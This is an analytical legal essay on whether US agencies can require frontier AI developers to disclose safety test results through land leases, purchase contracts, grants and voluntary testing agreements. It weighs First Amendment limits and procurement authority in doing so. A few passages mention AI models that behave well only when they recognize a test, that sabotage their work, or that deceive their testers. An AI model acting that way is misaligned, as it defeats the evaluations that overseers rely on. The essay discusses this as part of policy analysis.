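Foreign programs serve similar users. The coalition's comparison lists a £300 million British system, the AI Research Resource, for researchers based in the UK, and a European network of "AI factories" that researchers can use for free. The First Amendment doesn't limit the terms those governments set for their own researchers, but that wouldn't make the largest developers apply.

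### Leases on federal land

Large developers need land and electricity. Six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites to lease for frontier AI data centers, which could train a model about as good as the best at the time. Companies would compete for the leases, and the data centers were to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

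Disclosure began with the application, which had to include a plan for the frontier training the company proposed to do at the site and another for keeping the site secure. The government would have learned something about models before they existed, which is hard to do through purchasing. But the training plans would have described only intentions, which a developer can change.

The lease terms also required anyone who owned or operated a frontier data center on a federal site to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested models. The memorandum was meant to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of national-security and other significant risks from any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. Companies also had to take part in recurring assessments of the national-security implications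 of models developed on federal sites, and to report who had invested in the data center and the models running there.

This condition targeted frontier developers better than anything in the purchasing rules, but it was loosely drafted. Memorandums of understanding are often not legally enforceable, and a promise to "facilitate" evaluations doesn't commit a company to any particular test or deadline. The Defense and Energy Secretaries could leave out a term they thought inconsistent with national security or the public interest. The company that signed might not have been the developer. The order let one company own a data center and another operate it, and neither necessarily has access to a customer's unreleased model.

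The free speech question would have been unusual because the government was not paying for anything. Companies had to cover their projects' costs and pay fair market value for the land. The government therefore could not simply have argued, as it did in *Rust*, that it was choosing what to fund. It would have had to rely on its interests as a landlord, such as preventing the theft of a powerful model from a federal site.

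The testing term would probably have survived a court challenge anyway. It applied only to models with some connection to the site, and it mostly required access and cooperation, which *FAIR* suggests a court would treat as conduct. The riskiest word was "stored", because a developer that kept copies of all its models on the site's computers would have had to open all of them to evaluation, including those it had trained elsewhere.

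### What replaced the lease terms

No court had to decide the question, because the order lasted only six months. President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He signed the order on politically neutral chatbots the same day.

| | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Leases on Defense and Energy Department sites | Sites from the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments |
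| Money | Companies pay market rent and project costs | Possible loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments |
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute, plus recurring security assessments | No requirement |
| Security | Federal standards for protecting facilities and model weights | Security considerations for leases on military land |
| Investors | Companies report them | No requirement |

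The second order offered companies more but required less of them. Legally, this was a missed opportunity, because the government has a stronger claim to information when it contributes its own money.

The order does not forbid disclosure conditions, so an agency could still write one into a particular loan or lease. How well it could defend the condition would depend on the kind of support:

- A lender can ask about anything that affects repayment. That might include serious safety incidents that could lead to lawsuits, but probably not a model's score on a biology test.
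- A tax incentive normally goes to everyone who meets the terms Congress wrote, so officials have little room to add their own. A condition that Congress added would invite comparison with the veterans' tax exemption in *Speiser*.
- If an agency promises to buy a data center's computing power, it becomes a customer and can ask how secure the facility is. It has less reason to ask about models that other customers run there.
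- Military land comes closest to the old terms, because the order makes those leases subject to "security and force protection considerations". Those words support questions about guards and networks more easily than questions about what a model can do.

Much of this support would go to companies that have no models to report on. The order also covers projects to make gas turbines, electrical transformers, chips and networking equipment.

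Another part of the order gives agencies a small incentive to ask recipients for less. Federal aid does not trigger an environmental review if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it, and the order presumes a lack of control when the aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A duty to report test results probably would not count as control, but a cautious agency lawyer might advise against intrusive terms in order to keep the exemption.

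### Testing by agreement

The evaluations that Biden's order would have made a condition of a lease take place voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic reached testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

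Developers let the center test models before and after release. They may also provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This access reveals more about a model than an ordinary government customer's access does. In return, developers get outside testing and feedback, including from government experts who know things about weapons that a company cannot lawfully learn on its own. The center also serves as their point of contact, a role the Commerce Secretary gave it, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

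No contract, permit or grant appears to depend on signing the agreements, so they are not disclosure conditions. They raise no constitutional problem as long as companies are really free to refuse. Their main weakness is that same freedom, which leaves the center little recourse if a developer withholds a model or sends it too late for thorough testing.

Trump kept the voluntary approach in an order he signed on June 2, 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Mythos had shown how well AI could find and exploit security flaws. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order doesn't require companies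 to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). It also doesn't let officials approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

It is hard to judge how much the government learns this way. In early August the administration finished designing voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, but a White House official did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The testing framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI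 Safety* (2026), a critique of the June order, objected to accepting AI's outputs "on the basis of institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Confidential testing can inform officials, but everyone else has to accept the results without evidence they can verify.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier models. It calls for internal controls on each company's models, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The audits could produce much of the information a safety regulator would want. But the auditors report to the company's board, so officials may learn of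 a problem only if the company chooses to tell them.

The testing center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that, as of November, the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

### When a request becomes a threat

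A company may sign a voluntary agreement because it fears what officials will do if it refuses. The Supreme Court considered how to tell persuasion from coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. After a 2018 mass shooting at a Florida high school, she urged those companies not to do business with the NRA, a gun-rights group (Howe, in *Supreme Court rules for NRA in First Amendment dispute*). According to the NRA, she also met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

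All nine justices held that the NRA had a valid claim if its allegations were true. Officials may express their views and try to persuade people, but they may not use their power to punish or suppress speech. A court asks whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action. Relevant evidence includes the official's wording, tone and authority over the listener, any mention of consequences, and the listener's reaction.

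The ruling came at an early stage, when courts assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stressed that the NRA would still have to support them with evidence. Before the NRA could do so, an appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, ruling that Vullo was immune from damages. This immunity protects officials unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, so it will be harder for an official to claim now.

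Vullo allegedly used threats to suppress speech, but the principle should also apply to an official who uses them to compel a developer to produce a safety report. The Court reasoned that officials cannot do indirectly what the First Amendment bars them from doing directly. By the same reasoning, if Congress could order developers to open their models to government testers, an official who used a threat to get that access would not violate the First Amendment, though the official might well exceed their legal authority. A developer would have a stronger First Amendment claim if the threat were meant to force a public statement about catastrophic risk.

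The testing center is not a regulator, so an invitation from its scientists alone is hard to read as a threat. A request from the White House is easier to read as one, because developers know from the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic what the administration may do to a company that refuses. The more closely the center's staff work with the White House, the more easily a developer can argue that a request was an order.

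An official's power over a company does not by itself make a request coercive. A president may praise companies that sign an accord and criticize those that don't. An official who tells a hesitant developer that its export license is under review has probably coerced it, at least if the review is unrelated to the accord. Offering faster permits to companies that sign is not a threat, but it creates a disclosure condition, and a court would review it as one.

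Agencies can protect themselves by stating in each testing agreement that refusing to sign will not affect a company's contracts, permits or investigations. But some reluctant developers may then decide not to sign.

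## Five versions of a disclosure clause, tested against the law

Suppose a federal agency wants a year's subscription to a language model for 5,000 office staff. The developer is an American company that sells the same model to the public and has newer models in development. The agency's lawyers consider five clauses:

1. The developer gives the contracting officer, in confidence, the system card and dangerous-capability test results for the model the agency is buying.
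2. The developer publishes those documents.
3. The developer gives the contracting officer the same documents for every model it is developing, including unreleased ones.
4. The developer publishes an assessment of catastrophic risk from AI, using categories the agency chooses, or affirms that the risk is serious.
5. The agency bars its other contractors from using models from any developer that does not disclose.

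The results in the table are inferences from cases about other subjects, such as drug prices, AIDS grants and a dispute over military uses of AI.

| Clause | Could Congress order it directly? | About the purchase? | Fact or opinion? | Who receives it? | Could an affiliate comply instead? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for the purchased model | Probably | Yes | Mostly fact | Agency | Yes | Lawful (high confidence) |
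| Publication | Test results, probably | Yes, but for other readers | Mostly fact | Public | Partly | Probably lawful (moderate confidence) |
| Every model in development | Doubtful | Mostly not | Mostly fact | Agency | Yes, which defeats the purpose | Somewhat more likely to fail (low confidence) |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Probably not | Only if it covers just the purchased model | Opinion | Public | Partly | Probably fails (moderate confidence) |
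| Affirmation that the risk is serious | No | No | Opinion | Public | No | Fails (very high confidence) |
| Ban on contractors' use in agency work | Depends on the disclosure | Yes | Depends on the disclosure | Agency | No | Probably lawful for product facts (moderate confidence) |
| Ban on contractors' use anywhere | Depends on the disclosure | No | Depends on the disclosure | Agency | No | Fails (high confidence) |

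### Test results for the contracting officer

An agency has its strongest claim when it asks a seller about the product the agency is buying. The agency reads the disclosure as a customer, and the developer remains free to say what it likes elsewhere. The developer could even leave the duty to a separate company that handles its government sales, as long as that company could get the test results.

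The agency may not need to rely on its position as a buyer. Under *FAIR*, the military recruiters case, a condition is constitutional if Congress could impose the same duty by law. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) suggests that Congress could impose a disclosure duty. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, challenged an Oregon law that made manufacturers send a state agency reports on their prices. The court ruled for Oregon, treating product-specific economic information about drugs "available for purchase on the market" as commercial speech.

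PhRMA wanted judges to presume that strict scrutiny applies to any report the government requires, unless the report is commercial speech. According to *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, the court instead chose a "potentially strict" test, which reserves strict scrutiny for reports that require a political or ideological statement. A model's score on a hacking test is not a political or ideological statement, but it is also not economic information in the way a price is, so another court could decide that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

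The Supreme Court may also change the rule. PhRMA has asked it to hear the case, and in June 2026 the justices asked the Solicitor General for the federal government's views, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group critical of disclosure mandates.

The developer's best objection is relevance, since an office that drafts letters has no obvious need to know whether its chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen. The White House memorandum on AI purchases doesn't provide a reason either. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that the evaluations on the memorandum's list measure qualities such as bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. Hacking results are easier to justify, because the model may run on the agency's network with access to its files. For biology, the agency could offer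 the weaker reason that it is giving 5,000 people access to the model and wants to know what a malicious employee could do with it. If a court rejected that reason, the agency would probably lose the biology results but keep the rest of the clause.

### Publishing the same documents

In its 2013 ruling on the prostitution pledge, the U.S. Supreme Court asked what the pledge added to the existing limits on spending. A developer would ask what publication adds once the contracting officer has the documents. The agency could answer that outside researchers may find mistakes in the tests that its own staff would miss. This helps a buyer, but the agency needs it much less than it needs the test results.

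The argument that Congress could order publication directly is stronger here than it may look. Judge Bernal refused to block California's training-data law in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy. He noted that the Ninth Circuit has allowed compelled disclosures that inform people about "actual or potential" commercial transactions. Test results inform customers at least as well as a summary of training data does. But Bernal also acknowledged that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial state interest, so the government would have to explain how customers would use a pathogen score.

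How the agency words the clause matters too. Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be implicitly distinguishing disclosures that suggest a product is harmful, which they distrust, from disclosures that explain how it works, though the two stress that this is not a formal rule. A dangerous-capability result could count as either kind. "The model completed 30% of the hacking tasks" describes performance, but the same sentence under an official heading such as "Known dangers" reads as a warning label. The agency would be safer asking for every result on specified tests, including reassuring ones, and letting the developer leave its own opinions out of the published version.

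The agency could also publish the information itself. In Oregon the manufacturers report to the state, which must post the reports on its website. It must post even confidential material if it decides that publication is in the public interest, as PhRMA (2026) complains in its petition to the Supreme Court. If an agency copied this arrangement, the developer would be speaking only to its customer. Trade secrets would still be a problem because, as the Washington Legal Foundation points out, they can be property, which the government may not take for public use without paying for it. But a developer that had agreed in the contract to let the agency release a document would find it hard to argue that the government had taken anything.

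### Every model the company is developing

An agency would have trouble showing that Congress could order a developer to report on all its models. *Stolfi* concerned drugs already on sale. Bernal's reference to potential transactions might cover a model that goes on sale next month, but hardly one that the company will only use internally. California does require large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If courts uphold that duty, a federal clause asking for equally brief, confidential summaries should be safe under *FAIR*, though a clause asking for full test results would go further than California's requirement.

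So the agency would have to argue that unreleased models are relevant to its purchase because the developer uses the same training methods, staff and security for all its models.

The argument from training methods is partly right. If the developer discovers that its newest model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a purchased model trained the same way may have the same fault, and earlier tests may have missed it. The buyer has good reason to want to know, but this justifies a narrower clause that requires the developer to report any finding, from any model, that casts doubt on its results for the purchased one. That clause usually wouldn't cover the new model's biology scores.

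The argument from shared staff is the weakest, because an agency could use it to demand records about any product that any of its suppliers makes. One safety team may well test every model, and sloppy work on one suggests sloppy work on the others, but every supplier has employees who also work on other things. The judge in *Rung* was not persuaded by a similar inference from alleged labor violations on private jobs.

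Security is a better argument, but it also doesn't justify the full clause. A thief who breaks into the developer's network might reach the agency's data as well as the unreleased models. An unreleased model could also be a threat to the purchase if the developer uses it to write the product's code or help train the purchased model. The agency can reasonably ask how the company protects its systems, which models had access to the purchased one, and whether tests showed those models sabotaging their work. Security gives it no reason to ask about an experimental model that had no access to the product and wasn't used to build it.

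The agency's most convincing argument is that it is buying a subscription, and the developer may well replace the model before the year is out. A planned successor is therefore part of the purchase even before its release, and the agency can ask for its test results before the switch. The Energy Department's AI clause similarly requires advance notice of material changes to a model.

A narrower clause that covered only successors, internal models with access to the product, and relevant findings from any other model would probably be lawful. The full clause is somewhat more likely to fail than to survive, though this is the least certain of the five predictions. The Congressional Research Service describes the pledge as a policy that applied to the entire organization, not just the federal money, and a duty to report on every model has the same reach. But a developer that reports a score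 in confidence isn't professing a belief, and it can still say what it likes in public. A judge who thinks the 2013 ruling is mainly about belief could therefore uphold the clause. The better reading is that the ruling covers facts too, because the Court objected to using money to control speech outside the program, and a compelled statement of fact is still speech.

A developer might also escape the clause by moving its government sales to a separate company that held rights only to the purchased model. "Every model the company is developing" would then cover almost nothing. The agency could close that gap by extending the clause to parent companies and affiliates, but this would make the clause harder to defend because it would remove the developer's option to keep its other work separate. That option has saved several funding conditions in the Supreme Court.

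Knowing about unreleased models would also give officials new opportunities to interfere with them. In comments on the General Services Administration's draft AI terms, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) accused the administration of trying to "weaponize the federal procurement process" to influence AI companies' development decisions. A developer could cite such criticism to argue that the agency wants the reports as a regulator rather than as a customer.

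A military buyer would have a better chance of defending the clause. According to CCIA, the D.C. Circuit said in the Anthropic case that courts owe "more deference" to the Defense Department on questions involving "assessments of national security". If the purchased model were for a weapons system, a judge might accept a looser connection between it and the developer's other models. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the exclusion of a supplier, not deciding whether the Department could compel the supplier to speak.

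### A statement about catastrophic risk

The demand that the developer affirm a serious risk is the easiest clause to judge. Congress could not order a company to profess that view, the view does not describe the chatbot, and under the 2013 ruling, using an affiliate would not solve the problem. The agency could argue, as Justice Scalia did in dissent, that it may choose partners who share its aims. It could also say that it is paying for a message, since the government may send a message through its spending, as the trade news service MLex notes in writing about the order against "woke AI". This second argument would be a good answer if the agency had hired the developer to run a public information campaign about AI risk, but it hired the developer to supply office software.

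An assessment is harder to classify, because the developer reaches its own conclusions and the agency chooses only the headings. The Ninth Circuit has ruled against two similar California mandates, which required reports on social media moderation and on the risks that online services pose to children. Without a power to order the assessment directly, the agency would have to connect it to the purchase, and a survey of everything that might go wrong with AI covers far more than one chatbot. The headings are also a problem, because a developer that regards loss of human control over AI as science fiction would still have to write a chapter on it. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues.

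The agency's best reply is *Stolfi*. Oregon's law requires numbers and, according to PhRMA, "narrative justifications" for drug prices. Drug prices are a political subject, yet the Ninth Circuit upheld the law without applying strict scrutiny. A developer's explanation of why it considers a model safe enough to sell is fairly similar to a manufacturer's explanation of why a drug costs what it does. This argument gives the agency a fair chance of defending an assessment of the purchased model alone, particularly if only the contracting officer reads it. The argument is much weaker for an assessment of AI in general, because that isn't about a product.

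A cleaner option is for the agency to buy the assessment as a separate item with its own price, and let the developer decline it without losing the chatbot contract. Writing the assessment would then be the work the agency is paying for. The developer would have to remain free to reach its own conclusion, and the agency would get assessments only from companies willing to write them.

### Shutting out developers that do not disclose

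A rule against contractors using an undocumented model in their work for an agency would be fairly ordinary. If the agency can decline to buy such a model, it can probably decline a consultant's report written with one. The General Services Administration's March draft, which required contractors to name the AI systems they used, came close to such a rule. It also overrode the AI provider's commercial terms, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

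The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic also helps the agency. The 2018 supply-chain law lets an agency bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier for the agency's work, and the court upheld Anthropic's exclusion. In the passage Reason reproduced, Judge Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Department to continue a relationship it viewed as a security risk. The comparison is limited because a missing test report is poor evidence of a supply-chain risk.

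A ban on using the developer's models anywhere, even for private customers, would be very hard to defend. Defense Secretary Hegseth tried something similar when he barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this a "secondary boycott". The government conceded that no statute authorized the order but had not withdrawn it by the August judgment.

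Government lawyers had also described the formal designation much more narrowly than Hegseth's post did. They told the court that it applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Department project, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an account by the law firm Wiley. Contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system unless the Department separately told them not to.

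The broad ban raises a different free speech problem from the other four clauses because the developer has signed nothing and receives nothing from the agency. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued in the D.C. Circuit that the measures against Anthropic imposed unconstitutional conditions "Outside Relevant Contracting". One could go further and argue that a ban like this is a mandate enforced through the developer's customers, rather than a condition on the developer. On that view, a court should ask only whether Congress could order the disclosure directly. If the agency wanted an opinion about catastrophic risk, the ban would violate the First Amendment. If it wanted test results for models on sale, the developer's speech claim might fail, and a court would more likely strike down the ban because the agency had no authority to impose it.

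An agency might reply that it is regulating whom its contractors deal with, which is conduct rather than speech. That reply is weak under *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, where the Supreme Court held that officials may not use their power over insurers to punish a third party's speech. CCIA fears that the D.C. Circuit has turned a law against espionage into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement", but that ruling upheld an exclusion only from the Department's own supply chain.

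An agency could get what it wants from a ban even if the ban is unlawful. The California court observed that the Department could quietly enforce Hegseth's order by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had suggested that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. In the other case, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A developer facing losses that large would probably hand over its test results long before a judge ruled.

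### A grant or computing time instead of a purchase

Now suppose the agency instead gives the developer a grant to study how AI models deceive their testers. The first clause was very safe legally in a purchase, but here it covers only the models the researchers use, so its legal safety depends on how the project is designed.

Publication becomes easier to defend, at least for the study's own results, because agencies usually fund research so that other people can learn from it. The company-wide clause becomes weaker because the agency can't link the developer's other work to a subscription or a successor model, although it could ask about an unreleased model that the researchers tested.

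Using a grant instead of a purchase makes the biggest difference to the assessment of catastrophic risk, since an agency can fund that assessment as a research project. The agency can choose the questions, but if it also dictated the researchers' answers, it would invite the objection in *Velazquez*, where Congress had distorted the work of the lawyers it was funding. A requirement to affirm that the risk is serious would fail even more clearly in a grant than in a purchase, because the plaintiffs in the 2013 case were grant recipients.

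The agency could also require that the study use only models with published documentation, but it could not easily tell a university to avoid undocumented models in all its other research. *FAIR* upheld a condition that applied to a whole university, but Congress could have imposed that duty directly.

With public computing time, the funded program is whatever the developer runs on the government's machines. This changes the result for unreleased models. If the developer trains a model on a public supercomputer, that model is part of the program even if the company never sells it, and the agency can probably require its test results. Under *Rust*, that should hold even if the developer supplies the data and staff. Models trained elsewhere would be outside the program. The agency's best precedent for requiring their test results is the library filtering case, in which a condition covered computers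 bought with other money, but no opinion in that case won a majority.

A computing center also has its own reason to ask about hacking ability, because a model that can break into networks might endanger other users' projects on the same machines. It has no comparable reason to ask about pathogens. A requirement to publish the project's results should be easy to defend where the program already requires open research, as the National AI Research Resource pilot does. The center could refuse to run an undocumented model, much as an agency can keep one out of its own contracts, but it could not tell its users to avoid the developer in their other work. Even in exchange for free computing time, a demand for a general public assessment of catastrophic risk would probably fail in court, unless the project studied that risk. A demand for the public affirmation about catastrophic risk would fail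 whatever the developer ran on the machines.

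## Legal authority, bargaining power and enforcement

A clause requiring test results on the model an agency is buying should survive a free speech challenge, but the agency may still not get the results. It needs legal authority to write the clause, enough bargaining power to get the developer to accept it, and a way to tell whether the results it receives are true.

### What the procurement statute allows

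Most civilian agencies buy under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which Congress passed to create "an economical and efficient system" for federal purchasing. An agency may put restrictive conditions in a call for bids only as far as its needs require or another law authorizes. The president may also set policies for all agencies, if they are consistent with the act and the president considers them necessary to carry it out. An agency can cite its needs when it requires test results for a chatbot it buys. To put the same clause in every AI contract, the president would have to use the power to set policies for all agencies, and appeals courts disagree about how far that power extends.

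The broad reading of the president's authority over federal purchasing comes from the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price increases to slow inflation, and companies seeking federal contracts above $5 million had to certify that they complied. Labor unions sued, and the full court upheld the program 6–3. It read "economy" and "efficiency" to cover price, quality, suitability and availability, and required a "sufficiently close nexus" between those goals and the president's order. The court found that Carter's order met this test because slower inflation would eventually reduce what the government paid, even if a few low bidders lost contracts. It warned that it was not giving the president a "blank check".

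In 2003 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order by President George W. Bush that required contractors to post a notice about workers' rights to object to certain union fees. In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit noted with disapproval that the D.C. judges had called their own test "lenient" and accepted that the order might raise costs.

*Georgia* was one of several cases about President Biden's 2021 order requiring Covid-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. The government argued that fewer sick days would make contractors more efficient, which fits the reasoning in *Kahn* well. Judge Britt Grant rejected this argument in the lead opinion, reasoning that economy and efficiency are the act's purpose and that a statement of purpose doesn't grant power. In Grant's view, a president may only tell agencies how to use the powers the act gives them.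 Agencies can set "output-related standards" for what they buy, but not general health rules for the people who make it. The Sixth Circuit worried that the government's theory had no limit, according to Federal News Network's *Appeals court deals another blow to contractor vaccine mandate*.

| Appeals court | Vaccine requirement | Another rule for contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Against | Lifted a block on a $15 minimum wage |
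| Sixth | Against | – |
| Ninth | In favor (2023), but later vacated its ruling | Against the minimum wage (2024) |
| Tenth | – | In favor of the minimum wage |
| Eleventh | Against (2022) | In favor of union agreements on large building projects (2026) |
| D.C. | – | In favor of wage and price limits (1979) |

Several of these courts have issued rulings on both sides. In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), two of three judges ruled against the minimum wage. According to Arnold & Porter, the court held that a president may only carry out the act's operative provisions, which mostly govern the government's own contracting procedures. The Supreme Court has never settled the question, partly because Biden's orders ended before it could.

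The most recent appeals ruling favors presidents. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration* (2026), Chief Judge William Pryor upheld an order that generally requires union agreements on federal construction projects worth $35 million or more. Pryor held that Grant's opinion in *Georgia* did not bind the court, because the second judge in that majority had agreed only with the result. He also read "considers necessary" as giving the president substantial discretion. In June, the builders asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements and Executive Order 14063* (2026).

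A requirement to report a purchased model's hacking score should pass even under Grant's narrow reading, because the score describes the product. A requirement to report on every model in development would probably fail under that reading. It might pass in the D.C. Circuit if the government showed that a developer's weak security elsewhere could disrupt the agency's service. A requirement to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk has little to do with economical purchasing under any reading.

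The construction order also survived partly because senior officials could waive it where it would reduce competition or conflict with a statute. A president who wants a government-wide AI disclosure clause would be wise to include similar exceptions.

### Ordinary commercial terms

Agencies usually buy AI as a commercial product, under federal purchasing rules that favor speed and standard terms. Notice & Comment calls this the most common route for federal AI purchases and says it limits requirements that go beyond market custom. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, argued that the General Services Administration's draft AI clause conflicts with the rules' preference. The White House budget office has been pushing agencies further toward commercial buying, most recently in a memorandum described in Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026).

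The commercial preference makes the least informative requests the easiest, because it favors customary documents. An agency can more easily request a system card than unpublished results from a model with its safeguards removed.

The preference yields to terms that a statute or executive order requires. A president could order agencies to demand the unpublished results, but that would revive the dispute over presidential power, so a statute would be more secure.

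The Defense Department can also use "other transactions", a type of agreement that Congress exempted from most purchasing rules so that the department could work with companies that avoid government contracts. Its 2025 agreements with leading AI developers took this form, and it could have used that freedom to ask for unusual safety disclosures. Its best-known demand so far, in its dispute with Anthropic, was for fewer limits on how it could use the company's model.

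### When state purchasing becomes regulation

States don't buy under the federal act, but federal law can displace, or preempt, state regulation, and a purchasing rule sometimes counts as regulation.

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal labor law preempted a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies with three federal labor violations in five years. Wisconsin conceded that it wanted to deter labor violations, a job Congress had given to a federal board. The state wasn't trying to get better goods or lower prices.

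The Court ruled for the buyer in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts agency in charge of cleaning up the harbor required every contractor on the project to accept a union agreement that banned strikes. A private developer could have insisted on the same agreement to keep a large job on schedule, so the Court allowed the agency to do so too. Lower courts have since asked whether a rule serves the state's own interest in good work at a fair price, and whether it is narrow enough to show that the state isn't pursuing a general policy.

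A state that asks for test results on the translation tool it is buying resembles the Massachusetts agency. It would resemble Wisconsin if it refused to buy anything from a developer with three violations of AI safety law, or if it bought only from developers that publish risk assessments of all their models, including models the state will never use.

But a state is in Wisconsin's position only if its rule conflicts with a federal law, and Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing officials to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws. According to Arroyo's summary for Lawfare, they are not to propose preempting state laws on certain subjects, one of which is "State government procurement and use of AI" (quoted in Moore & Van Allen's *White House Executive Order*). The order itself does not preempt any state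 law. Preemption would require a successful lawsuit, an agency acting within its powers or an act of Congress, according to Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push*.

This exception limits only what officials may propose to Congress, so it protects states less than it appears to. It doesn't cover the Justice Department task force that the order set up to sue states over their AI laws, or the order's threat to withhold some federal broadband money. The administration could still sue a state whose purchasing rule it disliked.

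The main proposal in Congress is a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Section 121 would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A contract clause about a finished product doesn't obviously regulate development, but a rule against buying from developers that skip certain tests during training might, especially if a court relied on *Gould*. An express exception for state purchasing, like the one in Trump's order, would remove the doubt.

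The bill's supporters want one set of rules because "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", as they wrote in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The wider dispute was still going on in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted that EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since the December order.

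### What the government's business is worth

The Defense Department's two-year agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, or about $100 million a year. That is roughly 2% of the annualized revenue of more than $5 billion that Anthropic reported in August 2025. In June 2025, OpenAI won a one-year agreement with the same ceiling. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), so an agreement of that size would now equal about 0.4% of its revenue.

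Some federal budget figures are larger, but most of that money doesn't go to companies that train language models. The Defense Department asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, mainly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Civilian agencies have sometimes paid almost nothing for chatbots. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that agencies could get a year of ChatGPT or Claude for $1, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. These were introductory prices, but an agency paying $1 can't put much pressure on a developer by threatening to withhold payment.

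States have even less to spend. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed more than 600 state AI contracts from a 2023 dataset and found a median value of about $1 million. An abstract from the Law and Technology Workshop attributes weak state contracts to limited bargaining power, vendors knowing far more than buyers, and overreliance on generic templates. It recommends collective purchasing, which should help with all three.

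Contract values understate the government's leverage. A developer that charges $1 evidently wants something besides revenue, perhaps officials who get used to its product or a reputation for being safe enough for government work. Military contractors and banks may also follow an agency's lead. Anthropic gave up its defense agreement rather than accept the department's terms, but it went to court over the supply-chain designations, which threatened much more of its business.

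The legally safest form of pressure, refusing to buy, is therefore one that a large developer can usually afford to resist.

### Developers and models that escape

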